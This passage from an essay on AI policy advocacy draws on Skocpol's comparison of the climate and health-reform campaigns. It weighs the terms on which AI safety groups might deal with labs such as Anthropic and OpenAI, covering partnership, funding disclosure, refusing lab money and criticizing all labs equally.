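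Skocpol contrasted this with the campaign that helped pass the Affordable Care Act in 2010. Health Care for America Now (HCAN), a coalition of unions, consumer groups and community organizations, attacked private insurers as enemies of reform while others negotiated with them. It organized in dozens of states and raised $47 million over two years, much less than climate campaigners spent. It demanded a government-run insurance option but dropped that demand in the final weeks and kept lobbying for the bill. Skocpol credited this outside pressure with helping to keep nervous House Democrats supporting the bill.

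She wrote that reformers would still need to compromise with willing companies, but that these compromises couldn't succeed without a movement outside the negotiations. In AI policy, this would mean that some safety groups could negotiate with Anthropic while unions and artists attack it, as long as the negotiators don't ask the others to stop.

Skocpol's account doesn't prove that USCAP's structure caused the defeat. She put much of the blame on the Republican Party's move to the right. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight* called that shift the root of the problem and added that plenty of people outside the environmental movement had misjudged it too. A tougher green coalition would have faced the same Republican senators. Health reform was also a longstanding Democratic priority, and its supporters managed to finish the bill with a simple Senate majority.

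The comparison with Anthropic is also inexact in places. USCAP's dozens of members paid annual dues of $100,000 and negotiated a detailed plan. Encode and Anthropic had no such agreement, which is one reason Encode could denounce the leaked draft. The climate bill would have imposed new costs on the companies that helped write it, whereas SB 53 mostly required what Anthropic was already doing. Some Republicans have sponsored AI safety bills, while no Republican senator supported the climate bill in the end.

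Skocpol's point about second bets applies to Anthropic, which endorsed a state law and then drafted a federal bill that would have overridden it. Anthropic could benefit from either one, or do reasonably well with neither. A group that exists to pass AI safety laws doesn't have those options, and its position weakens the more it has promised the lab.

### Terms for dealing with a lab

Campaigns can choose among several sets of terms for dealing with AI labs, and they can combine some of them. For example, a group can refuse lab money and also criticize every lab.

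| Terms | Lab's public support | Technical advice | Lab's money | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full partnership | Yes | Yes | Yes | The lab helps decide the demands, and allies leave |
| Disclosure of funding | Yes | Yes | Yes | The campaign still depends on the lab |
| No lab money | Yes | Yes | No | The campaign may still spare the lab |
| Equal criticism of all labs | Probably | Probably | Sometimes | The lab may help less |

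Full partnership can win over a lab that had been an opponent. In 2025 OpenAI lobbied against a California bill on children's use of chatbots that Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, had co-sponsored, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. A few months later, in January 2026, the two organizations merged their competing ballot initiatives into one, as KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reported. Common Sense Media (2026) called the merged measure the strongest of its kind in the country and stressed that it had written the text itself. The measure was a considerable gain for the group because it would have banned advertising aimed at children and required companies to prevent emotional manipulation.

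Other advocates thought the initiative conceded too much. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined a coalition that sent OpenAI a letter asking it to withdraw the measure. The coalition objected that the protections were too narrow, that the measure limited families' ability to sue, and that it let a company write the rules for harms it was responsible for. By then, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations of teenagers. Before the letter was sent, the sponsors had put the measure on hold and turned to the legislature.

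OpenAI pledged $10 million to advance the measure, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*, and some groups supported it without knowing about the money. Telling them might have prevented what followed, and would have had almost no downside. Some would have declined to join, but the coalition lost at least two groups anyway and looked dishonest as well. Useful disclosure would give allies, before they sign, the amount of the lab's gift, its share of the budget, and any conditions attached. Anthropic's first announcement of its gift to Public First Action would not have met the last requirement.

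Disclosure doesn't make a group independent, however. An organization that gets 80% of its budget from a lab and says so publicly still has to worry about whether the lab will fund it next year.

**Refusing lab money** deals with that problem directly and still lets a group accept endorsements and advice. But lab money is hard to define. Dario Amodei and other Anthropic employees have given their own money to super PACs on the same side as the company, and its stock market listing has given many employees more to donate. A rule that covers only the company's own donations would miss these personal gifts, while a ban on gifts from all lab employees would turn away people acting on their own convictions. A reasonable compromise would be to cap the share of a group's budget that comes from any one lab and its staff.

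Governments could adopt a rule of their own. Under the guidelines for the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, nobody who works for the industry should sit on a body that sets tobacco policy. An AI version would keep lab employees off the committees that write testing standards but let them testify. A complete ban on contact would be foolish, since the labs know things about their models that regulators need to know.

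Equal criticism means applying the same standards to every lab, which won't always produce the same verdict. A union could ask each company how it obtained its training data, what its suppliers pay contractors, whether it trains on users' chats by default, and which state laws it wants Congress to override. The union could then report that Anthropic did better than OpenAI on the Illinois liability bill and worse on paying Reddit for its data.

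These terms best suit most unions and artists' groups, which have their own members and income and don't need a lab's money. These groups would still get most of the benefit of a divided industry, because Anthropic's disagreements with its rivals are already public. A small safety group with few other donors faces a harder choice. It might reasonably take some money, disclose it and cap it, but it should find out early whether the money depends on its silence, perhaps by publicly criticizing the lab on something that matters while it can still afford to lose the grant.
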